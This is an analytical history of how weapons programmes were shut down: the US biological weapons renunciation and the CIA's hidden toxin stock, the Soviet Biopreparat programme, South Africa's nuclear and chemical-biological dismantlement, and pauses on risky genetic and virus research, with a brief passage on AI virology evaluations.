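*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the US programme, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as it reached fruition after 25 years of effort. The official complaint that the weapons were unpredictable therefore needs some qualification. The programme's success shows that the United States gave up a real capability, though not necessarily a valuable one, since generals with a nuclear arsenal may have little reason to choose a biological weapon even if it performs well in trials.

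Public revulsion seems to explain the timing. The Vietnam War had made Americans far more critical of these programmes, and Laird's first memorandum was about criticism rather than strategy. In October, Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged extensive publicity for any renunciation because he thought past policy had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Nixon also wanted the credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it.

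The decision also protected the chemical arsenal. Laird had told his staff that it was important to stop using the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare) because it lumped two separate programmes together. Nixon made this the first point of his order, and dropping the shared term made chemical weapons easier to defend. He renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons but kept the stockpile for retaliation, and he exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

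Another argument for renunciation was that biological weapons are cheaper than nuclear ones, so a country that already has the bomb gains little from proving that they work and may lose a great deal if poorer states follow. This is a good strategic reason, but it is hard to tell how much it influenced Nixon, since neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. Judging by the surviving evidence, criticism at home probably prompted the 1969 review, and the weapons' low military value probably decided its outcome. If the government had thought it needed the weapons, bad publicity alone would probably not have made it give them up.

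### What the order left open

Nixon said publicly that the United States would confine its biological research to defensive measures such as immunization and safety. The National Security Council's secret *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (NSDM 35, 1969) repeated this limit but added that it "does not preclude research into those offensive aspects" of biological agents that defence requires.

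Some exception for offensive research was hard to avoid, because nobody can test a vaccine or a detector without knowing what it might face. But defensive research can itself create more dangerous agents, and from outside the laboratory it looks like weapons development. NSDM 35 did not specify how much offensive work was necessary or who would judge, though it did require a committee of senior officials to review the research every year.

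Eight months later, in July 1970, Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff told him that statements by officials, including Kissinger's own, showed no clear understanding of whether the new policy required any secret research. Congress kept asking about this, and the Pentagon had not given its view. Guhin recommended that the annual review cover classified programmes. The first review, in February 1971, identified only one subject that might need to stay secret, the characteristics of warning systems, because an enemy who knew them might find a way around them.

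The order left a larger gap for toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and which, unlike bacteria and viruses, do not multiply. Nixon's November announcement did not mention them. In December, Guhin and DuBridge both thought the government should class them as chemicals. Nixon had kept chemical weapons, so the wording of the order left room for a toxin programme to continue.

Kissinger asked for a separate study of toxins on 31 December. Laird's department favoured research on ways to make them by chemical synthesis, which the United States could not yet do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the option of developing and stockpiling both natural and synthetic toxins. Nixon rejected both positions. On 14 February 1970, 81 days after his first announcement, he also renounced toxin weapons, however they were made, and restricted the remaining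 work to defence. The White House explained that a synthetic toxin would have the same effects as a natural one.

That was a sensible way to close the gap, because it defined the banned weapons by their effects rather than their origin. If toxins had stayed legal, the Army could have kept growing dangerous bacteria in bulk for their poison.

### The toxin in the CIA's vault

The second order came while the Army was still working out what it owned, and it was never applied to one small stock. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated this in 1975, and its *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976) contains the testimony and many of the documents.

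Since 1952 the CIA had paid a unit at Fort Detrick, the Special Operations Division, to develop poisons and devices for secret operations. The project, called MKNAOMI, cost about $3 million over 18 years. By the late 1960s it had shrunk to maintaining a stockpile, for $75,000 a year. Only two or three CIA officers had access at any time, and they wrote little down. A later CIA director knew of only one operation for which the agency had issued one of the poisons, a shellfish toxin. In 1960 the pilot Gary Powers carried some over the Soviet Union as a means of suicide but did not use it.

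Nathan Gordon ran the CIA branch responsible for the project. In February 1970 he drafted a memorandum to the agency's director, Richard Helms, for a senior official to sign. It listed ten entries for disease agents, including anthrax and smallpox, and six toxins, including 5.193 grams of the shellfish poison. Gordon noted in the draft that none of this appeared on Fort Detrick's inventory, and he offered to move everything to a private company in Baltimore if Helms wanted to keep it. Gordon's superior, Sidney Gottlieb, decided not to send the memorandum, and the two men agreed to close the project and leave the materials to the Army.

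According to Gordon, an Army official then telephoned and offered to return the CIA's shellfish toxin before Fort Detrick listed the stock for destruction. Gordon talked it over with his project officer and a consultant and accepted. He put the containers in a freezer in a locked storeroom in Washington and did not tell his superiors. He expected about five grams and received nearly eleven. A CIA official later estimated that this was enough to kill at least 14,000 people.

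The officers seem to have kept the toxin mostly because they did not want to waste it. It was extremely hard to extract, and Sayre Stevens, who investigated for the CIA, thought the officers were so impressed by its value that they "simply could not bear to have it destroyed". Gordon spoke of its possible use in medical research, but in five years nobody did any research with it. He also agreed under questioning that his group had discussed whether a later administration might want such material for killing people, though he called this a philosophical conversation.

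Gordon gave two legal reasons for keeping the shellfish toxin. He said that it was a chemical, and that Nixon's order bound the Department of Defense and not the CIA. The first reason was weak, since Nixon had issued his February order to deal with toxins. The second was slightly stronger. NSDM 35 required the Secretary of Defense to recommend how to dispose of the stocks, but required the Director of Central Intelligence only to keep watching other countries, so nobody at the CIA had a written duty to destroy anything. But the order also stated that the United States renounced these weapons, and Helms testified that he had understood it to cover his agency.

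### Who knew, and what they were told

Helms said that he and his deputy for operations, Thomas Karamessines, agreed at once to comply. Karamessines said he told Gottlieb to return any such material to Fort Detrick for destruction, and that Gottlieb later reported that he had done so. Gordon swore that he never received an order from above to destroy the toxin and had learned of Nixon's decisions from the newspapers. William Colby, who was director by 1975, testified instead that the former branch chief remembered an instruction to have the CIA's materials destroyed, but that it came after the toxin had left Fort Detrick, and that the branch chief did not apply it to what he already had.

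The investigators could not settle the matter because they found no written order. Helms explained that he gave oral instructions constantly and that a secret organization would stop functioning if it wrote everything down. When Church asked who had told him that the toxins were gone, he replied that, in addition to everything else, "I read about it in the newspapers". He had not searched the agency's storerooms and thought all the stock was at Fort Detrick.

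Helms had also not mentioned the CIA's stock to the officials who carried out the 1969 review. He testified that he would not normally have revealed a secret activity to a study group of that kind. The people who wrote the options for Nixon may therefore never have known that the CIA also kept poisons at Fort Detrick, in which case they could hardly have written an order to deal with them.

### Why the Army's inventory missed it

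The military had a much more thorough procedure. On 9 January 1970 it told Fort Detrick's six laboratories to list their biological agents and munitions. The request did not cover toxins, which the Army added only on 17 February, after Nixon's second announcement. The laboratory's toxin list from that day recorded a little over two grams of shellfish poison.

Robert Andrews, a Pentagon official who testified about the records, thought the CIA's share had probably left Fort Detrick the day before the list was made, a coincidence he found very unusual. A senator then pointed out that the containers carried an inventory date of 18 February, a day after the list, which would mean that the toxin was still there when it was left off. Andrews agreed that this added to the confusion. The surviving figures do not help trace the toxin either.

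| Record | Shellfish toxin (grams) |
|---|---|
| Army annual report, June 1969 | 5.193 |
| Gordon's draft memorandum, February 1970 | 5.193 |
| Fort Detrick toxin inventory, 17 February 1970 | a little over 2 |
| Two sheets found with the containers, 18 February 1970 | 10.927 |
| CIA storeroom, 1975 | 11.405 |

The last two rows differ by about half a gram because the CIA already had that much in Washington. The rest is harder to explain. According to the two sheets, the toxin came from two Public Health Service laboratories, which supplied 5.000 and 5.927 grams. CIA witnesses said about half the total must have belonged to the Army. Andrews disagreed because the label "P600" on both containers turned out to be an accounting number for work the CIA had paid for.

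The inventory depended on each laboratory reporting what it considered its own, so the Special Operations Division could leave out material it was keeping for somebody else. Few people at Fort Detrick knew enough about the arrangement to object. The compartmentalization that had hidden the project from foreign spies also hid it from the officials trying to close it. The Pentagon also had no guidance for material that had already gone elsewhere. The committee found that Fort Detrick had sent shellfish toxin to more than 60 institutions, some of them abroad. Andrews knew of no express authority for this and understood it as ordinary scientific exchange.

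Accounts of the case sometimes overstate what the CIA kept. Wampler describes a stockpile held in violation of the ban that included 100 grams of anthrax, as well as smallpox. Those items come from Gordon's draft list of the stock at Fort Detrick. Colby testified that, according to military records, the Army destroyed that stock in 1970, and neither anthrax nor smallpox appears on the storeroom's inventory. The storeroom did contain 8 milligrams of cobra venom and a range of other poisons and drugs. Colby conceded that keeping the shellfish toxin violated Nixon's order but considered the status of other lethal items a technical question.

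### How the toxin came to light

The CIA found the toxin after an officer's remark, not through an inspection. In 1973 the agency's leaders told employees to report any past activity that might have been improper, and nobody mentioned the toxin. Colby kept repeating the instruction. In April 1975 an officer who was not directly involved brought up the old connection with Fort Detrick, and this led Stevens to investigate. The people he asked at first stressed parts of the project that turned out not to matter. Stevens did not think they were lying, but he admitted that their answers had made him pursue the matter less vigorously. He went on to search the records and then the storerooms, and on 20 May searchers found the containers in a little-used vault about eight feet by ten.

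By then the toxin had been there for more than five years. About fifteen people had access to the vault in that time, counting replacements and a secretary who knew the combination. Colby told the White House as soon as he knew, and the committee in mid-June. He had found no sign that anybody had used the toxin. At the time of the hearings, at least one of the officers responsible still worked for the agency, and Colby had not yet decided on a punishment.

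The United States did end its military biological weapons programme, and the eleven grams of toxin the CIA kept in a freezer did not amount to an arsenal. But CIA employees still broke Nixon's order, even though it came from the top and was about as clear and public as such an order can be. They were loyal and thought they were being careful with something valuable. Helms called the agency unusually disciplined, and he may well have been right, but there was no one outside the small group involved who knew what it had and would check that it was gone.

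### What destruction removed and what it left

Destroying the military stocks took much longer than renouncing them. Laird sent Nixon his plan in July 1970, and the White House approved the details that December, after asking for a study of the environmental effects. The Army reported in November 1972 that it had finished, at a cost of $15 million. Senator Charles Mathias said at the hearings that Fort Detrick had destroyed its agents once and then repeated the procedure three or four times, partly to convince Americans and foreign governments that the renunciation was real. DuBridge had asked for this kind of publicity. Small laboratory samples were less well documented. Andrews had documents on the weapons destroyed at Pine Bluff but could find none on how much toxin the laboratories had disposed of.

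Laird's plan also called for transferring the biological laboratories at Fort Detrick and the plant at Pine Bluff, which the Pentagon would no longer need, to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), Nixon had Fort Detrick turned into a centre for cancer research. Converting the buildings probably did more than burning the stocks to make the decision last, because an army that keeps its plant can grow a new stockpile fairly quickly. Once another department's scientists have moved in, a general who wants the buildings back has to take them from people with their own budget and supporters in Congress.

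Knowledge was harder to dispose of than the weapons. Laird planned to cut biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million, but work continued on how agents behave, which any defence needs. In 1975 Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland still had toxins for defensive research. Charles Senseney, who had developed dart weapons in the Special Operations Division, still worked for the Department of Defense, and Edward Schantz, another former employee called to testify, had become a professor at the University of Wisconsin. Such skills fade gradually when people stop practising them, so an order could not remove them at once.

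The government also kept its files on the programme. Pentagon investigators located 104 boxes of records in a government repository in Suitland, Maryland, and picked out 17 that looked relevant, four of them from the Special Operations Division. In 1977 the Army published a two-volume history of the programme, with documents on its contracts with universities and companies. Nixon's orders could not erase people's knowledge of how the weapons worked, and neither could the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that the United States signed and the Soviet Union secretly broke. When letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, investigators looked for a connection to the old programme.

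## Do closed weapons programmes stay closed?

The US Army was still destroying its germ weapons when the Soviet leadership decided to build a far larger programme of its own. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the decision to the end of 1971, when the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion. Soviet leaders had therefore already approved a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention when the Soviet Union signed it on 10 April 1972. The convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons.

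### Biopreparat

Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention, and its draft banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site inspections. The text that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated dropped both provisions. Laboratories could therefore study dangerous germs legally, and foreigners had no right to visit them to check the purpose of the research.

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines and to some extent was one. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes about 40 facilities, with staff split about evenly between work on new weapons and work on cures and antidotes. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, the organization's former deputy director, gives more than 40 sites. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 for the whole programme, including the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health, so the figures for Biopreparat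 alone may include some sites that belonged to other parts of the programme.

Much of the danger lay in at least seven or eight standby plants, which together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. The main purpose of the expansion had been to apply genetic engineering, but the stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of a germ warhead on an intercontinental missile. The sprayers and bomblets that did exist could have reached Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States.

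In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible, including Matthew Meselson, who had advised Kissinger against germ weapons. Meselson led a team that visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

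Other governments could do little about their suspicions in 1979. The convention lets a member complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has used that procedure, in 2022, and the treaty still has no formal verification system.

### What the defectors changed

The programme's secrecy broke in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain. His institute was one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, according to CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. Ken Alibek defected in 1992. Information had also leaked between compartments inside the programme. According to a paper from the CSWMD, an American centre for the study of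 weapons of mass destruction, Biopreparat's scientists learned about the programme's origins and plans from military colleagues who talked while they worked together or relaxed.

The Soviet programme continued for a time after it was exposed. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg cites Politburo documents showing that Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left in place the officers who had run it. In September 1992, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to foreign visitors, then stalled in the negotiations until they broke off in 1996.

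American and European programmes paid to convert the civilian facilities run by Biopreparat and the Ministry of Agriculture, and outsiders could then see what went on inside. The three main military laboratories were still closed to them when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that Russia denies having a stockpile or doing illegal development, and that Western doubts continue.

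### Why the Soviet Union broke the treaty

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme partly because many people in Moscow thought the Americans were cheating. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. American agencies had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that a secret offensive programme was continuing, without telling the rest of the government. The National Security Council and the CIA discovered this in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the expansion.

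Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and weapons scientists, concludes that the deception did not influence the decision. He adds that the available Central Committee documents never mention the deception and that Soviet intelligence never located an American programme. The documents are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992. The failure to find a secret laboratory might not have reassured anyone who was sure it existed. The interviews are stronger evidence, but people recalling the decision twenty or more years later may not know what persuaded the Soviet leaders.

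The programme also had powerful supporters. Leitenberg names a small group of senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff, and officials who supervised the arms industry. They had new techniques to try, and the treaty gave them little reason to fear being caught. Distrust of the Americans probably made the breach easier to justify, but it doesn't look like the main cause.

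The American programme helped its Soviet successor more directly. Almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American work before 1969. The Pentagon had also carelessly published technical reports, which the Soviet Union apparently obtained.

### How South Africa took its bombs apart

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up voluntarily. It finished six devices, one of them meant only for an underground demonstration, and left a seventh incomplete. Stumpf (1995), a talk by the official who chaired the committee in charge of dismantling them, describes a three-stage plan. The government never went past the first stage, which was to neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If an invasion threatened, it would have told powers such as the United States in private, and if that brought no help, it would have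 announced the weapons or tested one.

Stumpf attributes the decision to disarm mainly to the end of the threat. The government had worried about Soviet-backed Cuban troops in Angola since 1975, but by 1989 the fighting there had reached a ceasefire. President F. W. de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) would help once he had begun to reform apartheid. Many observers have also suspected that the white government did not want to leave the bomb to a government elected by the black majority.

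South Africa's nuclear weapons were easier to give up because the armed forces had little use for them. Kelley (2020) argues in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that the weapons did not suit the open-country war in Angola, and that a serious safety defect left the military without a usable device between 1982 and 1988. The government capped the programme at seven devices in 1985, four years before de Klerk took office.

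The dates below come mostly from *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | The government decides to stop producing weapons |
| February 1990 | The plant that made the weapons uranium closes, and de Klerk orders the devices destroyed |
| July 1990 | Engineers begin taking the devices apart |
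| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 6 September 1991 | The last weapons uranium returns to the Atomic Energy Corporation |
| 16 September 1991 | The agreement that admits inspectors takes effect |
| 17–23 March 1993 | Officials destroy most of the documents |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the programme |
| April–August 1993 | Inspectors examine the former weapons sites |

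South Africa removed the uranium before inspectors arrived, and it shredded the weapons programme's documents in the week before it admitted the programme had existed. Stumpf points out that the NPT did not require a new member to disclose a programme it had already ended. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that South Africa's first declaration to the inspectors did not mention the weapons, and that the IAEA's 1992 report did not mention any sign of them.

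De Klerk told parliament that the country had fully dismantled the devices before it joined the NPT. But Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the inspection team, writes that they stayed in storage without their uranium until 1993, in case the government changed its mind. The IAEA report seems to fit his account, because it does not date the destruction of the non-uranium components to 1991 and describes it as only nearly complete in April 1993.

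### How inspectors checked the account

The hardest question was whether South Africa had hidden some of its highly enriched uranium. VERTIC (2021), a group that studies treaty verification, describes the effort to answer it as the only practical attempt to work out how much bomb material an enrichment plant had produced outside international inspection.

Enrichment separates natural uranium into a small amount rich in U-235 and a large amount of leftover material called tails. Apart from losses inside the plant, all the U-235 that goes in has to come out in one or the other:

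U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the product + U-235 in the tails + losses

Inspectors could therefore estimate the product by subtracting the tails and losses from the feed. But a small mistake about the tails becomes a large mistake about the product. If the tails contained 1,000 kilograms of U-235 and the measurement was 5% too low, 50 kilograms would seem to have gone into secret product, twice the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. In South Africa the tails filled more than 270 cylinders and held far more U-235 than the weapons material did. Nobody had measured them precisely, because they were worth so little.

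In 1992 the U-235 figures did not balance. Inspectors spent 21 months comparing declared production with thousands of operating records, including those for periods when the plant had shut down. They also studied how much U-235 the plant's unusual process had lost and how much the plant could have produced. By September 1993 the gap had shrunk enough that the IAEA said it was reasonable to conclude that the figures were consistent. This finding falls short of proof, but twenty-year-old records probably could not have supported a stronger one.

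Inspectors also matched the numbers on surviving components against the logbooks for each weapon, traced the transfers of uranium between the weapons factory and the Atomic Energy Corporation, and took samples. Kelley describes a piece of metal from an explosives test that unexpectedly carried traces of weapons uranium. The South Africans explained that the factory had machined the part on the same lathes it used for bomb components. Their answer was more convincing because the inspectors had worded their questions to avoid revealing what they had found.

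South Africa had no record of how it took apart the demonstration device, or of the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experiments. An independent auditor watched the return of the weapons uranium but not the destruction of other parts, which Kelley calls haphazard. The engineers paid little attention to computer codes.

The inspectors recommended destroying any remaining part, drawing or photograph that would reveal the design. They considered an item destroyed if rebuilding it from the remains would take longer or cost more than starting again. They applied a similar standard to the two shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari for nuclear tests, and in July 1993 they watched workers plug the shafts with sand and reinforced concrete. But destroying design records also destroys evidence. The IAEA asked South Africa to keep its archive for only three more months, then lost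 most of its own notes and photographs. Some turned up in 2008, and a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

The programme's staff were harder to deal with than its uranium. Half the staff at the newest weapons laboratory lost their jobs in 1991. In 1993 Kelley's team found that another former weapons site was making magnets of a kind used in uranium centrifuges. Kelley thinks this may have helped the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, though he does not show that it did. The IAEA returned to the main sites in 2004 and saw no nuclear activity at the places capable of it. In 2010 it concluded that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. South Africa melted down its weapons uranium and placed it under inspection but never destroyed it, so keeping the programme closed still depends partly on custody of that uranium.

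### Project Coast

The same government also had a chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, which it ended much less cleanly. The programme began in 1981, six years after South Africa ratified the Biological Weapons Convention. *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981* (Gould, 2005) lists the programme's aims as new incapacitating agents, covert weapons for assassinating opponents of apartheid, and protective equipment for troops.

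Gould describes South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programme as driven by one man, the army doctor Wouter Basson. It operated through front companies, illicit deals and personal relationships, outside ordinary political, military and financial controls (Gould and Folb, *Project Coast*, 2002). De Klerk's government ended it in 1993, but of the country's biological, chemical and nuclear programmes, only the nuclear one underwent international verification (Heinonen, *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, 2016). After police arrested Basson on drug charges in 1997, investigators found trunks of project documents that should no longer have been in private hands. Much of what the public knows about the programme comes from those papers, a 1998 Truth and Reconciliation Commission hearing, and Basson's trial, which ended in acquittal.

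Part of the difference is physical. A state needs a large plant and tons of uranium to make a few bombs, and inspectors can compare what went in with what came out. They can't do this for bacteria, which multiply, so a few milligrams kept in a freezer can replace everything a government burns. The rest comes from how the two programmes worked. Armscor, the state arms company, kept a logbook for each bomb, while Basson's network had strong reasons not to keep records.

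### Can people forget how to build a weapon?

A closed programme might reopen for as long as its former staff remember what to do, because inspectors can count uranium but cannot measure skill. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the skill would eventually disappear. Textbook physics would survive, but designing a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which people lose if they do not practise it and pass it on. After a break of perhaps two generations, they argued, a country would have to reinvent the weapon to some degree, so the world could partly "uninvent" it.

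The argument, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on three kinds of evidence, the first of which is the Manhattan Project. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

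The second is a series of interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that even computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace judgement, which they had learned from older colleagues and from tests. A voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958 gives their view some support. During the pause, staff came to trust their calculations more, partly because some older designers had left. When testing resumed, an experiment showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on some weapons.

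Britain set out to copy an American bomb that some of its own scientists had helped design, and it still took longer than the Manhattan Project. Iraq had computers and plenty of money, and it bought much of its equipment abroad in the 1980s. But by 1991 it had neither enough material for a bomb nor a settled design, and a shortage of skilled people was one of the main reasons.

MacKenzie acknowledges a weakness in these comparisons. Almost every country had to produce its own uranium or plutonium as well as design a weapon, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Britain and the Soviet Union were also poorer than the United States and recovering from a war. Countries may therefore have been slow to copy the weapon as much because they lacked factories as because they lacked skill.

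Rebuilding would also probably be quicker than the first invention. A later team would already know that a bomb works and which approaches to skip. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had. Some skills would survive in the nuclear power industry, and much once-tacit knowledge now exists in computer programs and in machines that anyone with enough money can buy. MacKenzie concedes most of this, and also that a group content with a crude device might avoid many of the difficulties.

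South Africa offers some support to both sides. It built its bombs for less than 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate, with what Kelley calls crude technology from early in the Second World War. But when the programme passed from nuclear scientists to mechanical engineers in 1979, the scientists were shut out, and the engineers took more than seven years to complete a device that met their own standards. The IAEA attributes most of the delay to strict safety requirements, so lost skill explains at most part of it.

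Losing skills does seem to delay the rebuilding of a weapon, but the word "uninvent" overstates the effect. MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction. If rebuilding takes years and needs a large staff and new fuel plants, intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing before it succeeds. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea from individual skills to the whole system of materials, institutions and beliefs that supports a weapon. On that view, disarmament is fairly easy to reverse if a government lets its designers retire but keeps its laboratories, budgets and military plans.

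### Biology and AI

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, makes a similar argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). After the Sverdlovsk accident, the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant received written procedures and experienced staff from older sites but still took years to get production working. She found that the American programme also relied on teams that had learned together, and had trouble moving processes from the laboratory to the factory. Secrecy made the Soviet programme's work harder, because researchers who were not allowed to talk to each other could not easily learn each other's skills.

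Bomb designers are losing their tacit knowledge, but a Nature editorial reports a suggestion by British researchers that the need for such knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle in biology. DNA-copying machines are one example of technology that reduces this need. If the suggestion is right, a germ programme closed in 1970 may be easier to restart today than it was in 1980, even though its original staff have died.

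The evidence is mixed on whether AI lowers this barrier further. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) asked models and virologists practical questions about failed experiments, which test knowledge people usually gain in the lab. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts, even on questions from their own specialties. But in the small laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave novices no clear advantage. Answering questions about an experiment is probably easier than doing it by hand. Both studies used models from 2025.

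## Did the pauses on risky genetic and virus research hold?

Since 1974, scientists and governments have several times paused research that might create a dangerous organism. Most researchers complied, and the experiments usually went ahead later under new rules, sometimes in the same laboratories. Since 2024, biologists have also been trying to stop work on mirror-image bacteria before anyone can make them.

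### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and another biologist telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria got into people. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1974 combining DNA from different organisms had become much easier, and Berg and ten other scientists published a letter naming the experiments that worried them most and asking laboratories everywhere to put them off. The experiments included giving bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses.

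The letter had no legal force. Berg later said that university and company laboratories everywhere had observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected them, so this is hard to confirm, but few laboratories could do the work yet. The signers were also leaders in the field, unlike Szilard in 1939, and they were giving up experiments of their own. The moratorium did not restrain the Soviet biological weapons programme.

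About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with containment rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed riskier. The rules included both physical barriers, such as sealed rooms, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists still ruled out a few experiments, including some with the most dangerous pathogens.

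The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976 and enforced them through its grants. The guidelines are a condition of every award to an institution that does this kind of research, according to a comparison of NIH's current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026). The institution must register a biosafety committee and report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the rules by trying gene therapy on one patient in Israel and another in Italy without his university's approval. NIH cut off some of his funding as a result.

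A company that took no NIH money had no duty to follow the guidelines. In 1977 and 1978, Congress debated bills to cover everyone but passed none, and companies mostly followed the rules voluntarily. NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens, and would still apply through grants. The draft was under consideration in late November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, so the existing guidelines still applied.

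Critics have objected more to how few people chose Asilomar's precautions than to the precautions themselves. Most of the participants were scientists with an interest in the research going ahead, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. The organizers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The narrow agenda probably explains why the participants could agree in less than four days. But it left out research that is safe enough in the laboratory but could be misused to cause harm, and virologists ran into that problem in 2011.

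### Two bird flu papers

Gain-of-function research alters infectious agents or toxins in ways that increase their ability to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts. Its aims are to design vaccines, prepare other defences and predict how viruses will evolve, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

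The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two groups with NIH funding each made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

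In December 2011 a board that advises the American government on biosecurity asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Health officials and researchers with a good reason would get the details privately, but the government found no workable legal way to arrange this. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts how the virologist Michael Imperiale and the other board members then had to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all. In March 2012 they backed full publication, unanimously for a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by the end of June, though the Dutch government first made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

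In January 2012, while the board's first recommendation still stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers had announced a voluntary pause on such experiments. They meant it to last 60 days but kept it going for a year. In January 2013 they declared it over in countries that had settled the conditions for the work, so laboratories with American funding had to wait for new federal rules.

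The pause seems to have held, but it covered only new experiments, and the results that had caused the alarm were published during it. They would have been difficult to keep secret anyway, because Fouchier had already described his work at a conference and two groups had reached similar results independently.

### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox near Washington. That October the government stopped funding new studies meant to add functions to the viruses that cause influenza and two severe respiratory diseases, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The Scientist's *dual-use research* connects the funding decision to the laboratory lapses.

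The pause initially halted 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them, leaving 11 on hold. Some virologists had complained that it stopped work on laboratory animals for testing MERS treatments, which few people would consider reckless. The pause could not stop privately funded research, or research at foreign laboratories that had no American support. Fouchier's laboratory was affected only because NIH paid for its research.

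In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause and added a review for proposals to make viruses more dangerous, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. A panel at NIH's parent department would weigh the risks and benefits before NIH awarded a grant. The panel considered only three projects in its first five years, partly because officials at the funding agency chose which proposals to send. By early 2019, more than four years after the pause began, the government had approved new bird flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

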